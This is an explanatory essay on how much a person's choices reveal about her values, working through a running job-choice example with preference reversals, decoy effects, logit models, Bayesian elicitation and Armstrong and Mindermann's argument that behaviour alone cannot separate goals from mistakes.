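In some experiments, people chose between two gambles and also put a price on each. One gamble offered a high chance of a moderate prize, such as an 80% chance of €10, and the other a low chance of a large prize, such as a 20% chance of €40. People often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Far fewer did the opposite. Psychologists call this pattern a preference reversal, and many have taken it to show that people have no stable preference between the gambles and that their answers depend on how they are asked.

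O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that random error can produce the same lopsided pattern in people whose preferences never change. Suppose a hundred people all value a gamble at €16, so they should all choose it over a sure €14. Each makes a random error when choosing, as if the gamble's value to her had moved up or down. If these errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of €4, they push the value below €14 for about 31 people, who take the money. If the same people instead state the gamble's value, and their errors have a standard deviation of only €2, about 16 will name a figure below €14.

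An experimenter would see 31 people prefer the sure money when choosing and 16 when valuing. If the errors in the two tasks are independent, about 26 people would take the money yet value the gamble at more than €14, while only 11 would do the reverse. This gap appears even though everyone had the same preference throughout and neither task was biased. Choosing was noisier than valuing, which pushed the choices closer to an even split.

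The analysis covered 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers. In 70–80% of them, people did choose the safer option more often than their valuations implied. But even under the strictest assumptions tested about noise, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones were clearly incompatible with stable preferences.

This test is fairly easy to pass, because those assumptions allow half of all possible combinations of results. When O'Donoghue and colleagues used data that linked each person's choices to her own valuations, and assumed that preferences and errors were normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings. A rejection might also mean that the assumption of normal distributions was wrong. In about half the groupings people were more cautious when choosing, and in the other half they were more cautious when valuing.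 The evidence for instability is therefore better than the simple test suggests, but it does not support the traditional claim that choosing generally makes people more cautious than valuing does.

### Options that nobody wants

An option that nobody picks can also change the answer. Suppose a second firm in the city offers Mara the same work for less money. She would never choose it over the first firm's offer, but it makes the first offer look good by comparison, and she may now prefer that offer to the hospital. If the extra offer came instead from another hospital, with the same pay as hers but an hour further from her parents, her present job might look better. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and the inferior option a decoy. No set of weights can explain it, because the totals for the firm and the hospital don't depend on what else is available.

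In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) tested whether decoys also affect decisions about other people's welfare. They started from an experiment with gambles that the psychologist Douglas Wedell published in 1991. In one question, people chose between a 40% chance of $25, a 30% chance of $33, and a decoy that offered a 40% chance of only $22. In the matching question, the first two gambles stayed the same, but the decoy was a worse version of the 30% chance of $33. In about 15–20% of such pairs, Wedell's participants switched their choice with the decoy, each time picking the gamble it was a worse version of.

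Hao and Lewis recast the gambles as rescue plans after a natural disaster, kept the same numbers, and found almost the same pattern. The strength of the effect varied across the other dilemmas they wrote, some of which described the options without numbers. This was partly because participants disagreed about how to rank the features, and a decoy works only on someone who considers it inferior.

Random slips can't explain these results, because they would make people switch equally often in both directions, and here the switches followed the decoy. Mara knows what pattern to look for, so she can test herself by leaving out every offer she would certainly refuse and comparing the remaining two again.

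### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Answers can also be consistent with one another and still depend on something arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had business students turn the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of several products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories, and then named the most they would pay. Those with high numbers offered well over 50% more, on average, than those with low ones. Yet the students were sensible about relative values. Nearly all, for instance, offered more for the better of two wines.

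This pattern is called coherent arbitrariness because the first answer is arbitrary and later answers are consistent with it. The size of the effect is uncertain. When Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the experiments in 2014, they found a much smaller effect.

Mara could easily do the same. If she begins by asking whether an extra €5,000 a year would make up for living six hours away, she may settle on about €8,000, then ask for less at three hours and more at nine. If she had begun with €20,000, all her figures might have been higher and still have risen with distance. She would pass a consistency test either way, and would notice the problem only if she started again from a different number.

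### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

Slovic and many other psychologists concluded from such findings that people often construct a preference when asked, rather than recalling a stored ranking, and that how they are asked helps determine the result.

The economist Charles Plott, who had helped bring preference reversals to economists' attention in 1979, argued instead that people do have consistent preferences but have to discover them through practice, feedback and real incentives. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. In his view, people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive and partly random, but with experience their choices should settle down and reveal what they wanted all along.

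Both sides expect inexperienced people to be inconsistent, so the studies of inconsistency can't show which side is right. Growing consistency can't either, since a person might be sticking to a rule she made up at the start. The two sides disagree about where people end up. If Plott is right, Mara should reach roughly the same trade-off between salary and distance whichever question she starts with. If preferences are constructed, the trade-off she reaches may depend on the starting question, yet feel like her own in each case.

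Ariely and his colleagues reported that their effect didn't shrink as people gained experience with what they were valuing, and that markets didn't necessarily reduce it. This is evidence against Plott's view, at least for the goods and experiences they used. The kidney studies aren't a fair test of his view, because no participant learned how a patient fared. But when the choice was easy, participants gave the same answer at least 99% of the time, which would be surprising if people constructed every preference from scratch. A reasonable guess is that people have settled preferences where the options are familiar or far apart, and construct them where the options are new and evenly matched.

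Mara knows what it is like to live twenty minutes from her parents, but she has never lived six hours away. A trial month in the city would give her the kind of experience Plott had in mind, although choosing to go might itself change what she values. Meanwhile, she can start with a salary at which she would certainly stay and raise it until she would leave. On another day, she can start with a salary at which she would certainly leave and lower it until she would stay. If she stops at €61,000 and €63,000, she has a fairly definite preference. If she stops at €50,000 and €80,000, she probably hasn't settled how much money would make up for the distance.

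## Estimating values from a few noisy choices

If Mara sometimes gives different answers to the same question, no set of weights will fit everything she says. She can still estimate her weights, but she needs a model in which people sometimes choose the option they value less.

### The random utility model

In a random utility model, a person chooses better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random amount that changes from one occasion to the next, and she takes whichever option has the higher total at that moment. The random part can stand for a slip, a passing mood, or anything about the situation that the model leaves out. In the most common version, the logit model, the chance that she chooses A over B is

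P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)))),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the idea behind this formula in 1959, and the economist Daniel McFadden developed it into a standard tool in the 1970s.

Her chance of picking A depends only on the difference in utility between A and B. If they are equally good, she picks A half the time. If A is better by 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3, 95% of the time. This fits the kidney studies, where people changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close. The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate values from choices, so someone who picks A 75% of the time values it about 1.1 more than B.

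For Mara, the utility of each option is a weighted sum of its scores on money, family and helping others. When she first compared her two jobs, she could have doubled all three weights without changing the result. In the logit model, doubling them changes how often she picks each option, because the size of the weights also reflects how consistent she is. With weights of 1 on money and 2 on helping, she would give up one unit of money for one more unit of helping 73% of the time. With weights of 3 and 6, her rate of exchange is the same, but she would accept the trade 95% of the time. Weights of 3 and 4 imply a different rate but also give 73%, so to learn her rate, Mara has to vary the amount of money she would give up instead of repeating the same question.

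The model treats Mara's inconsistent answers as random departures from her true utility function. According to an article on the online forum LessWrong, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen were the first to describe algorithms that learn a utility function from inconsistent behaviour in this way. Methods that assume consistent choices can extract only trivial utility functions from such behaviour. For example, if Mara says yes on Sunday and no on Thursday, only functions that rank the two options equally fit both answers exactly.

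The departures may not be random, though. The same article describes Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm's suggestion that some of them occur when habits overrule deliberate evaluation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman add that people have false beliefs and plan badly. Such errors can all push in the same direction, and then more choices won't cancel them out.

### Updating on one choice at a time

Suppose Mara fixes her weight on money at 1 and is sure that her weight on helping is either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. One unit of money or helping is one point on the scale she used to score the two jobs. She then accepts the hospital's offer to swap some paid overtime for work at its free clinic, which means one unit less money and one unit more helping.

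If her weight on helping is 0.5, accepting lowers her utility by 0.5, and the logit formula gives her a 0.378 chance of doing it anyway. If the weight is 2, accepting raises her utility by 1, and the chance is 0.731. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the prior probability of each weight by the chance it gave to what she did, and then divide by the total:

0.5 × 0.731 / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.378) = 0.66.

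The probability of the higher weight has risen from 50% to 66%. If she accepts three such offers in a row, it reaches 88%. If she accepts two and refuses one, it is only 62%.

Mara should expect some refusals even if she cares a lot about helping. With a weight of 2, she would accept all three offers only 39% of the time. On average she would need about a dozen offers before she could be 95% sure that the higher weight was right. The calculation also assumes that the random part of each choice is independent of the others. If she asks herself the same question three times in one evening and remembers her answers, she gets much less evidence than three independent choices would give.

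Taken at face value, her refusal of the property company put her weight on helping at 0.5 or more. In this model, the refusal is useful evidence about the weight but doesn't prove it. If the weight is exactly 0.5, the two jobs tie and she would refuse half the time. If it is 2, the hospital comes out ahead by 6 and she would refuse 99.8% of the time. Starting again from even odds between these two weights, the refusal raises the probability of the higher one to 67%.

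Two possible weights are too few, so researchers usually start with a bell curve over each weight. The same rule then shifts and narrows the curve with every choice.

### What different choices reveal

If Mara had to give up nothing to do the clinic work, she would accept with probability 0.622 if her weight on helping were 0.5, and 0.881 if it were 2. She would probably say yes either way, so one yes would raise the probability of the higher weight to only 59%, and three would raise it to 74%. She would learn more from a refusal, which would cut the probability to 24%, but a refusal would be less likely. On average, she would need about 18 of these offers to reach 95% confidence, compared with a dozen that required her to give something up.

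A choice gives no direct evidence about a value that both options serve equally well. The hospital and the property company were equally close to Mara's parents, so family drops out of the formula when she compares them. However many such choices she made, she would learn nothing about how much weight she gives family, unless she already believed that people who care about helping also tend to care about family.

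People seem to understand much of this intuitively. Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, gave 43 students 47 cards, each of which showed a person's choice between bags of sweets. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. Here are six of the choices with their average positions, where 47 is the strongest evidence:

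| Bag the person took | Bags the person left | Position |
|---|---|---|
| X, A, B, C, D | none on offer | 1 |
| X, A | X, B; X, C; X, D | 7 |
| X, A, B, C | D | 14 |
| X | A | 34 |
| X | A; B; C; D | 42 |
| X | A, B, C, D | 47 |

The students ranked all the choices in which every bag contained X low, because those choices give little evidence of how much someone likes X, just as Mara's choices between local jobs give little evidence of how much she values family. They ranked the person who turned down four sweets in one bag to get X highest. That person probably values X about as much as the other four together, since the alternative is an unlikely mistake.

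Jern and colleagues then ranked the choices with a logit model and Bayes' rule. The model's positions differed from the students' by 2.3 places on average. Two simpler methods did worse: ranking the choices by how surprising they were gave an average error of 7.0 places, and ranking them by how likely they would be if the person liked X best gave 17.8. The second method overrates choices such as taking the only bag on offer, which everyone would do whether or not they liked X best. Bayes' rule avoids this mistake by comparing how likely a choice is under different preferences.

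The agreement was weaker when the options were unpleasant. Another 42 students saw someone's choices between sets of electric shocks and judged how tolerable that person found a shock at a certain place on the body. Of the 39 students left after excluding three outliers, 20 fell into two groups whose rankings resembled some version of the model. Nine others followed simple rules more closely, such as counting the shocks, and ten fitted no group. So Mara should perhaps be more careful about what she concludes from her two Christmases at work, since she may have been choosing between two things she disliked.

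*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) also found that people don't expect others to choose perfectly. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) found that a similar model matched young children's inferences. The choosers in the sweets experiment were fictional, so nobody could check whether they really liked X. The experiment shows that people reason roughly as the model recommends, but it isn't evidence that the model recovers what real people value.

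### How many choices are enough

In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) study how many choices a researcher needs to learn a person's preferences between gambles. Each gamble pays different amounts in different states of the world, and the person multiplies each payoff by how probable she thinks that state is. The researcher has to infer those probabilities. Mara's problem has the same mathematical form, with values in place of states and weights in place of probabilities.

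The answer depends on how flexible the theory is. Basu and Echenique measure flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of questions for which the theory can fit every possible combination of answers. For example, one theory is that Mara always gives helping the same weight relative to money. One answer can't refute this theory, but two can. If she refuses to pay one unit of money for a unit of helping but agrees to pay two, no weight fits both answers.

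The number of choices needed is on the order of

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of new choices that the estimate may get wrong, and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample will produce an estimate worse than that. For weighted sums the VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of states, and with three it is at most 3. If Mara wants to predict 90% of her choices and accepts a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives (3 + 3)/0.1 = 60. This isn't an exact count, since the result holds only up to a constant factor, but the formula does show what drives the number. Halving the error rate doubles it, while reducing the risk of failure from 5% to 1% adds only about a quarter.

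The assumptions are strong. The person must never make a mistake, and her preferences must follow a weighted sum in which each extra point counts as much as the last. The choices in the sample and the ones the researcher wants to predict must also be drawn at random from the same pool.

More flexible theories need far more data. One of them lets a group of states count for more or less than the sum of its members. Mara might want something like this, because money and family probably don't simply add up for her. But such a theory needs more than 250 choices with ten states, and more than 180,000 with twenty. Basu and Echenique also consider people who have several sets of probabilities in mind and judge each gamble by the worst of them. With three or more states, no number of choices is enough to learn such a person's preferences reliably.

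Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, allow for mistakes. They assume only that a person picks the option she prefers more than half the time, and they don't need to know how often she errs. Their estimate is the ranking that explains her choices with the fewest mistakes. As the choices accumulate, it converges on her true ranking, provided that the questions are drawn at random from the full range of options, she is almost never exactly indifferent, and the researcher suitably restricts the possible rankings.

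However, mistakes can greatly increase the number of choices needed. If the theory isn't too flexible, that number grows no faster than 1/*r*², where *r* is how much better Mara's true ranking predicts her choices than a clearly different one would. If she becomes so erratic that *r* halves, she may need four times as many choices.

Knowing her ranking might still not give Mara the right utilities. In *Recovering utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show that a series of estimated utility functions can fit more and more of a person's choices and still converge on the wrong function. They avoid the problem by studying choices between amounts of money, where more is always better. This is true of Mara's scale for money but may not be true of her scale for family, because she might enjoy seeing her parents every week more than every day.

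### Life's largest choices

Sixty choices are easy to collect in a supermarket, but Mara has turned down only two jobs in six years. At that rate, she would need 36 years to collect even a dozen informative offers, and her values could easily change in that time.

She can't repeat her choices either. The property company made its offer once, and she can't tell from a single refusal whether that was the time she chose against her own values.

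The offers Mara gets also depend on where she applied and whom she knows, so her past choices may be a poor sample of the ones she'll face later. Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*, expect important life decisions to be rare and very uncertain and to involve many conflicting values, and they note that the consequences are often costly or irreversible. Mara's past choices therefore offer the least evidence about the decisions for which she most needs their guidance.

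### What fills the gaps

With so few choices, Mara's estimate depends heavily on what she believed beforehand. If she had started with a 20% probability on the higher weight instead of 50%, accepting three costly offers would have raised it to 64%, not 88%. After twenty typical choices by someone whose weight really was 2, the probability would be about 98% starting from 20% and 99% starting from 50%, so the prior would hardly matter.

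She could base her prior on what people in similar positions have chosen, or on her own sense of what matters to her. Either way, she should check whether she updates it. When people try to learn what others prefer, they tend to start from their own preferences, and *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* cites earlier work in which those preferences continued to influence people despite contrary evidence. Mara may be just as slow to revise a flattering view of herself.

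She can also give more weight to past choices that resemble the present one. In case-based decision theory, a person scores an action by recalling what happened when she took it before, multiplying the value of each result by how similar that situation was to the current one, and adding the products. *Learning What to Want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015) presents a related method that doesn't use utilities. It treats a past choice only as a sign that the option was acceptable in its context, and counts two contexts as more similar when they share more options.

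The hospital was an option every time Mara turned down another job, so this method would treat those occasions as somewhat similar to the new one. But she would learn only about the hospital from them, because the firm in the city has never been an option before. She could instead compare features and pick the job abroad as the closest match, because it was also well paid and far from home. This is sensible, but it assumes that pay and distance are the features that matter, which is part of what she wants to find out.

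A third way to work with little data is to assume a simple formula. A weighted sum of three scores has only two unknown rates of exchange (plus a number for how consistent she is), so each choice can help predict all the others. If the formula is slightly wrong, her predictions will be slightly off however much data she has. With only a handful of choices, that error is usually a smaller problem than the error from a formula so flexible that it fits her slips along with her values.

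### Predicting choices in real dilemmas

Bhatia and colleagues tested a weighted sum on dilemmas that people had actually faced. They used a language model, GPT-3.5, to search millions of posts from Reddit advice forums for those in which someone was choosing between exactly two options, and to list three benefits and three drawbacks of each option. A second program scored these reasons on 207 attributes, ranging from money to loyalty, that psychologists and other researchers had identified as relevant to decisions. The final collection contained over 100,000 dilemmas.

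The language model's summaries seem fairly accurate. When 49 people checked a sample of 100 dilemmas, they judged about 96% of the descriptions of the options and 90% of the reasons to be correct. The dilemmas also resembled decisions people face outside Reddit. The researchers asked 497 American adults to describe important decisions from their own lives, and the frequencies of the attributes in these decisions correlated at 0.90 with their frequencies on the main forum.

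Many of the posts described conflicts between money or work and relationships. Leaving aside sex and romance, the most common conflict on the main forum was between closeness to family and financial prudence, which is similar to Mara's. The researchers asked 300 people to imagine facing eight dilemmas of this type and rate how strongly they preferred one option over the other. After condensing the 207 attributes into a smaller number, they estimated separate weights for each person.

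The weighted sums explained 24% of the variation in each person's ratings. Because eight ratings are so few, even randomly generated attributes explained 14%. The difference of about ten percentage points is the fairer measure of success.

In another, more convincing test, the researchers predicted people's ratings of one dilemma from their ratings of others that involved similar attributes. This explained 14% of the variation between people, and 17% in a second study, in which 300 people considered dilemmas about marriage and money. Predictions from age and gender, or from random attributes, explained less than 2%. So there is some consistency in how people resolve such conflicts across quite different situations, and a weighted sum captures part of it, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

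The researchers also asked about 300 people to write down their thoughts while considering a single dilemma, then choose, and then mark each thought as a benefit or cost of either option. The balance of benefits and costs explained 42% of the variation in preferences for a family dilemma. In a second group of the same size, it explained 32% for a dilemma about marriage. Some people may already have been leaning one way and listed thoughts to match. The reasons Mara writes down beside her answers may still help her a good deal, since she has so few answers. All these choices were imagined, so they don't show whether people choose the same way when the consequences are real.

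### Choosing the next question

Mara can't arrange to receive more job offers, but she can choose which imaginary ones to consider. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) describes a standard method for this, called Bayesian optimal experimental design. For each possible question, she works out how uncertain she would be after a yes and after a no, and averages the two, weighted by how likely each answer is. The expected information gain is her current uncertainty minus this average, and she asks the question with the highest gain.

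When the weights of 0.5 and 2 are equally likely, Mara's uncertainty is exactly one bit. This table shows how much of it she can expect to remove with a single question:

| Question | Chance of yes if weight is 0.5 | Chance of yes if weight is 2 | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of helping for free | 0.622 | 0.881 | 0.067 |
| One unit of helping for 1 unit of money | 0.378 | 0.731 | 0.093 |
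| One unit of helping for 1.25 units of money | 0.321 | 0.679 | 0.095 |
| One unit of helping for 10 units of money | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two units of helping for 2.5 units of money | 0.182 | 0.818 | 0.315 |

The best price for one unit of helping is 1.25, halfway between the two weights. At ten units of money she would refuse with either weight, so the question is useless. Doubling both sides of the trade more than triples the expected gain, because the differences in utility double while the random part stays the same size. This advantage may be smaller in practice if large imaginary sacrifices are harder to judge, making her answers noisier. The 2024 paper therefore looks for questions that are informative and that people can answer reliably.

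Finding the best question among many can take a lot of computation. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, study how to adapt questions to a group's answers. Their search usually builds on the most promising option so far but sometimes tries one at random, and they show that it is more efficient than a purely random search.

The most informative question isn't always the most useful. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) points out that often only a small part of the information about someone's preferences affects the decision at hand. An alternative is to ask the question whose answer is expected to improve the final choice the most, which is the one with the highest expected value of information.

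This means Mara should ask about family first, for example how much pay she would give up to live an hour closer to her parents. The hospital scores 5 points lower than the firm on money, 6 points higher on family and 2 points higher on helping. If money has a weight of 1 and family a weight of 0.5, she should go to the firm if her weight on helping is 0.5 and stay at the hospital if it is 2. But if family has a weight of 1, it outweighs the difference in money by itself, and she should stay with either weight on helping. She should also stay with either one if her weight on family is anywhere above about 0.67, and go with either one if it is below about 0.17. She needs to ask about helping only if her weight on family is between those two values.

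## What choices alone cannot settle

Mara could estimate her weights quite precisely by answering enough well-chosen questions, if the random utility model describes how she chooses. The model assumes that she knows what each option offers and usually takes the better one. Without those assumptions, even a complete record of what she would choose in every possible situation fits several different sets of values, a problem called underdetermination.

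Suppose Mara had turned down four well-paid jobs in distant cities, instead of just the one abroad. Here are three accounts of why:

| Account | What she wanted | What she believed about the jobs | How she decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devotion | To stay near her parents | They were secure | She took the option she preferred |
| False belief | Higher pay, if it would last | They would soon disappear | She took the option she preferred |
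| Fear | To go | They were secure | Her nerve failed each time |

All three accounts predict Mara's four refusals, but they have different implications for the new offer. If she refused out of devotion, she has good reason to stay. If she misjudged the jobs, she should find out how secure the firm is. If she was afraid, she should probably give her past refusals little weight. A fifth refusal wouldn't help her decide between the accounts, because it would fit them all.

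### What the chooser believed

Suppose each of the four jobs Mara was offered scored 5 points higher than the hospital on money, 6 points lower on family, and the same on helping. If a job folded soon after she arrived, she would have moved away from her parents and gained nothing. Let her weight on money be 1, let her weight on family be *w*, and let *p* be the probability she gave to the job lasting. The job is then worth 5*p* − 6*w* more to her than the hospital, so she refuses it if *w* is above 5*p*/6.

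If she was certain that the jobs would last, her refusals imply a weight on family of at least 0.83. If she thought they had only a 30% chance of lasting, a weight of 0.25 is enough to explain the refusals. An observer who doesn't know *p* can't tell these cases apart, and seeing forty refusals of the same kind instead of four wouldn't help him.

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Economists rightly want theories they can test, but in his view some wrongly assume that such theories can't mention subjective states. A person's preferences and beliefs together predict what they will do, and economists can test that prediction. But they can't infer someone's preferences from a choice without knowing what that person believed.

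One remedy is to learn Mara's beliefs from other choices. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from choices between gambles, if those choices meet certain conditions. Suppose Mara takes a job with the firm and values a ticket that pays €100 if it folds within a year as highly as €30 in cash. If a euro is worth as much to her whether or not the firm folds, she thinks it has a 30% chance of folding. If a euro would be worth twice as much to her once she was out of work, the same valuation implies a probability of only about 18%. The observer therefore needs to know something about her values to learn her beliefs from the bet. He also lacks the bets themselves, because nobody offered Mara any when she turned down the four jobs.

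### How to describe the options

Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. One of his examples is a dinner guest who takes nothing when a single apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. She is only being polite, but she violates the weak axiom, because she chooses taking nothing over taking an apple in the first case and does the reverse in the second.

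This reversal looks like good manners, whereas the same kind of reversal looked like an error when decoys produced it. The two cases differ in the reasons behind the choices, which the choices alone don't show.

An extra option can also change what someone believes. In another of Sen's examples, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain this with a ranking that never changes. She likes tea in a house without cocaine best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people use cocaine, and taking cocaine least of all. She learns from the offer that people use cocaine in the house. Similarly, Mara might turn down the job if the firm also offered to pay part of her salary in undeclared cash, even though she could insist on being paid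 properly.

The usual way to remove the guest's apparent contradiction is to describe her options more fully, so that she ranks "taking an apple and leaving one" above taking nothing, and taking nothing above "taking the last apple". Bossert and Suzumura instead keep the simple descriptions and add a list of what a norm forbids in each situation. They require only that the guest's choice be at least as good as every option the norm permits. When one apple is left, the norm forbids taking it, so we cannot infer from her restraint how much she likes apples. If the list is empty, their theory reduces to the ordinary one.

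Without some limit, either method can make any choices consistent. Mara contradicted herself when she divided tokens between herself and the charity, buying (2, 5) on Monday and (5, 2) on Tuesday. But if the date is part of the description, she never faced the same option twice. Each bundle she bought then only has to rank above the others available that day, and no chain of comparisons can connect the two days. A list of norms could also make her choices consistent by forbidding everything except what she chose. Bossert and Suzumura's framework allows any list that leaves at least one option in each situation, though they don't recommend arbitrary norms.

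If an observer makes all of Mara's choices consistent by counting every difference between options, her past choices no longer help predict her future ones. For example, if "a job abroad in March" and "a job abroad in April" are unrelated options, refusing one is no evidence that she would refuse the other. So someone has to decide which differences count. It may help to allow plain facts, such as the number of apples left, and exclude verdicts such as "rude", though this would still allow the date. A better rule is to treat two options as different only if the difference matters to the person choosing, but applying it to Mara requires already knowing what matters to her, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

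Mara's four refusals have the same problem. The jobs she refused may have been far from home, may have come up in years when her father was unwell, or may have meant starting again among strangers. These descriptions could all be accurate, and each suggests a different value.

### Separating goals from mistakes

The third account, fear, raises a harder problem, because it means Mara might know all the facts and still act against what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study a general form of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asking how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do.

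Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much she wants it. The planner turns those wants into actions, and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only her policy, meaning what she does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that he knows this policy perfectly, so his trouble inferring what she wants can't come from having too little data.

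Even then, every possible reward function fits her behaviour if he pairs it with a suitable planner. Here are three extreme ways to explain why Mara refuses a job:

| Explanation | Reward for refusing | Reward for accepting | How the planner works |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pursues her goal perfectly | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| She works perfectly against her goal | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
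| She has no goal | 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever the rewards are |

The minus-sign trick also works on more realistic explanations. Suppose Mara loves her parents and acts accordingly, with a few lapses. The observer could reverse all her wants and give her a planner that reverses them back. The Mara he describes would hate being near her parents but behave in exactly the same way, lapses included.

Other ambiguities, such as the scale of the rewards, are less serious. If the observer knew that she was perfectly rational, he could learn more by watching her in a wider range of situations. But if he doesn't know how rational she is, more observation may not help, and his advice could be very bad for her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a course of action falls short of the best one available. Whatever the observer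 does on her behalf, his regret is at least half the largest regret possible under some reward function that her behaviour can't rule out.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, doesn't rule out the explanation that Mara is a perfect self-saboteur. Nobody seriously believes this explanation, and it seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

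If a planner and a reward function fit Mara's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. This step takes only a short extra instruction, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three extreme explanations are hardly more complex than the policy, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can be. The perfect pursuer needs the policy, a reward of 1 for whatever Mara does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The self-saboteur needs the same things plus a couple of minus signs. The agent with no goal needs only the policy and a reward of zero for everything.

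A sensible explanation has to produce the same behaviour and specify which choices were mistakes and how large those mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to take a lot of extra information. For the students whose bids depended on their social security numbers, a full explanation would have to include how much the numbers affected each bid and why the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine.

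People don't agree on these judgements. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The policy doesn't supply the judgements either, so the sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones. Even if it weren't, its mirror image, in which Mara hates her parents, would be almost exactly as simple.

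This argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was a single character long, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. Given that assumption, they prove that the extreme explanations are among the simplest. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible one is more complex, and support this partly by pointing out that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for separating goals from mistakes. They also find that the problem remains when a program's running time counts as part of its complexity.

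Even if a good explanation should predict new choices, successful prediction can support a rule about Mara's choices without showing whether a goal, a habit or a fear explains them. "Mara puts her parents first" predicts new choices better than a list of past refusals does. But "Mara refuses any job more than an hour from her parents" predicts them just as well, and it could describe any of the three.

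Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. A few modest assumptions may be enough to infer the rest from behaviour.

### Inferring beliefs and temptations too

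In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use assumptions of this kind to infer a person's preferences together with her beliefs and her susceptibility to temptation. They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value, where *k* measures impatience.

If *k* is 1, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so a person would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44, and $100 in 30 days for $3.23, so she now plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day she will change her mind and take the $100. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this reversal, while a "sophisticated" one does.

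The researchers imagined people looking for lunch in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. One diner takes the shortest route to the café, passes a donut store on the way and eats there instead. This is odd if she simply wanted donuts, because the other branch was nearer to where she started. It makes sense if she is naive, wanted to eat at the café and gave in to temptation. Another diner reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut store, as a sophisticated person might.

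The model starts with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, and levels of impatience and random error, and updates them with Bayes' rule, as Mara did with her weight on helping. From the path that ends at the donut store, the model infers that the diner is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than donuts, because she set out for it, but not enough to resist the donuts.

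Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people rated explanations of one of the two routes. They knew that the diner had accurate information about the restaurants, and had seen her go to the café twice before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation on the route to the donut store, or avoided it on the longer route.

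In the second experiment, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one saw a diner end up at the donut store, and 40 saw one take the long route past a noodle shop that was closed. Many now explained the route by a false belief, such as thinking the noodle shop was open, or by a preference for one donut store over the other. The three most likely kinds of explanation for each route were the same for the model and the participants, and temptation ranked below false beliefs and preferences. So people interpreted much the same behaviour differently depending on what they already knew about the diner.

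In the third experiment, 50 people saw a diner go to the donut store twice and to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, whereas a model that left out temptation inferred that she preferred donuts. Of the participants, 54% thought she preferred the café. This is only weak evidence that people agree with the model, since the reported margin of error was 7 percentage points and the share of people who hold a view doesn't measure how confident any one of them is. Still, about half of them didn't assume she preferred what she chose most often.

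The diners were fictional, so there was no right answer about what they wanted. The experiments test whether the model's assumptions match people's, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need other standards to judge the model. The results also don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model leaves out the possibility that a diner works against her own goals.

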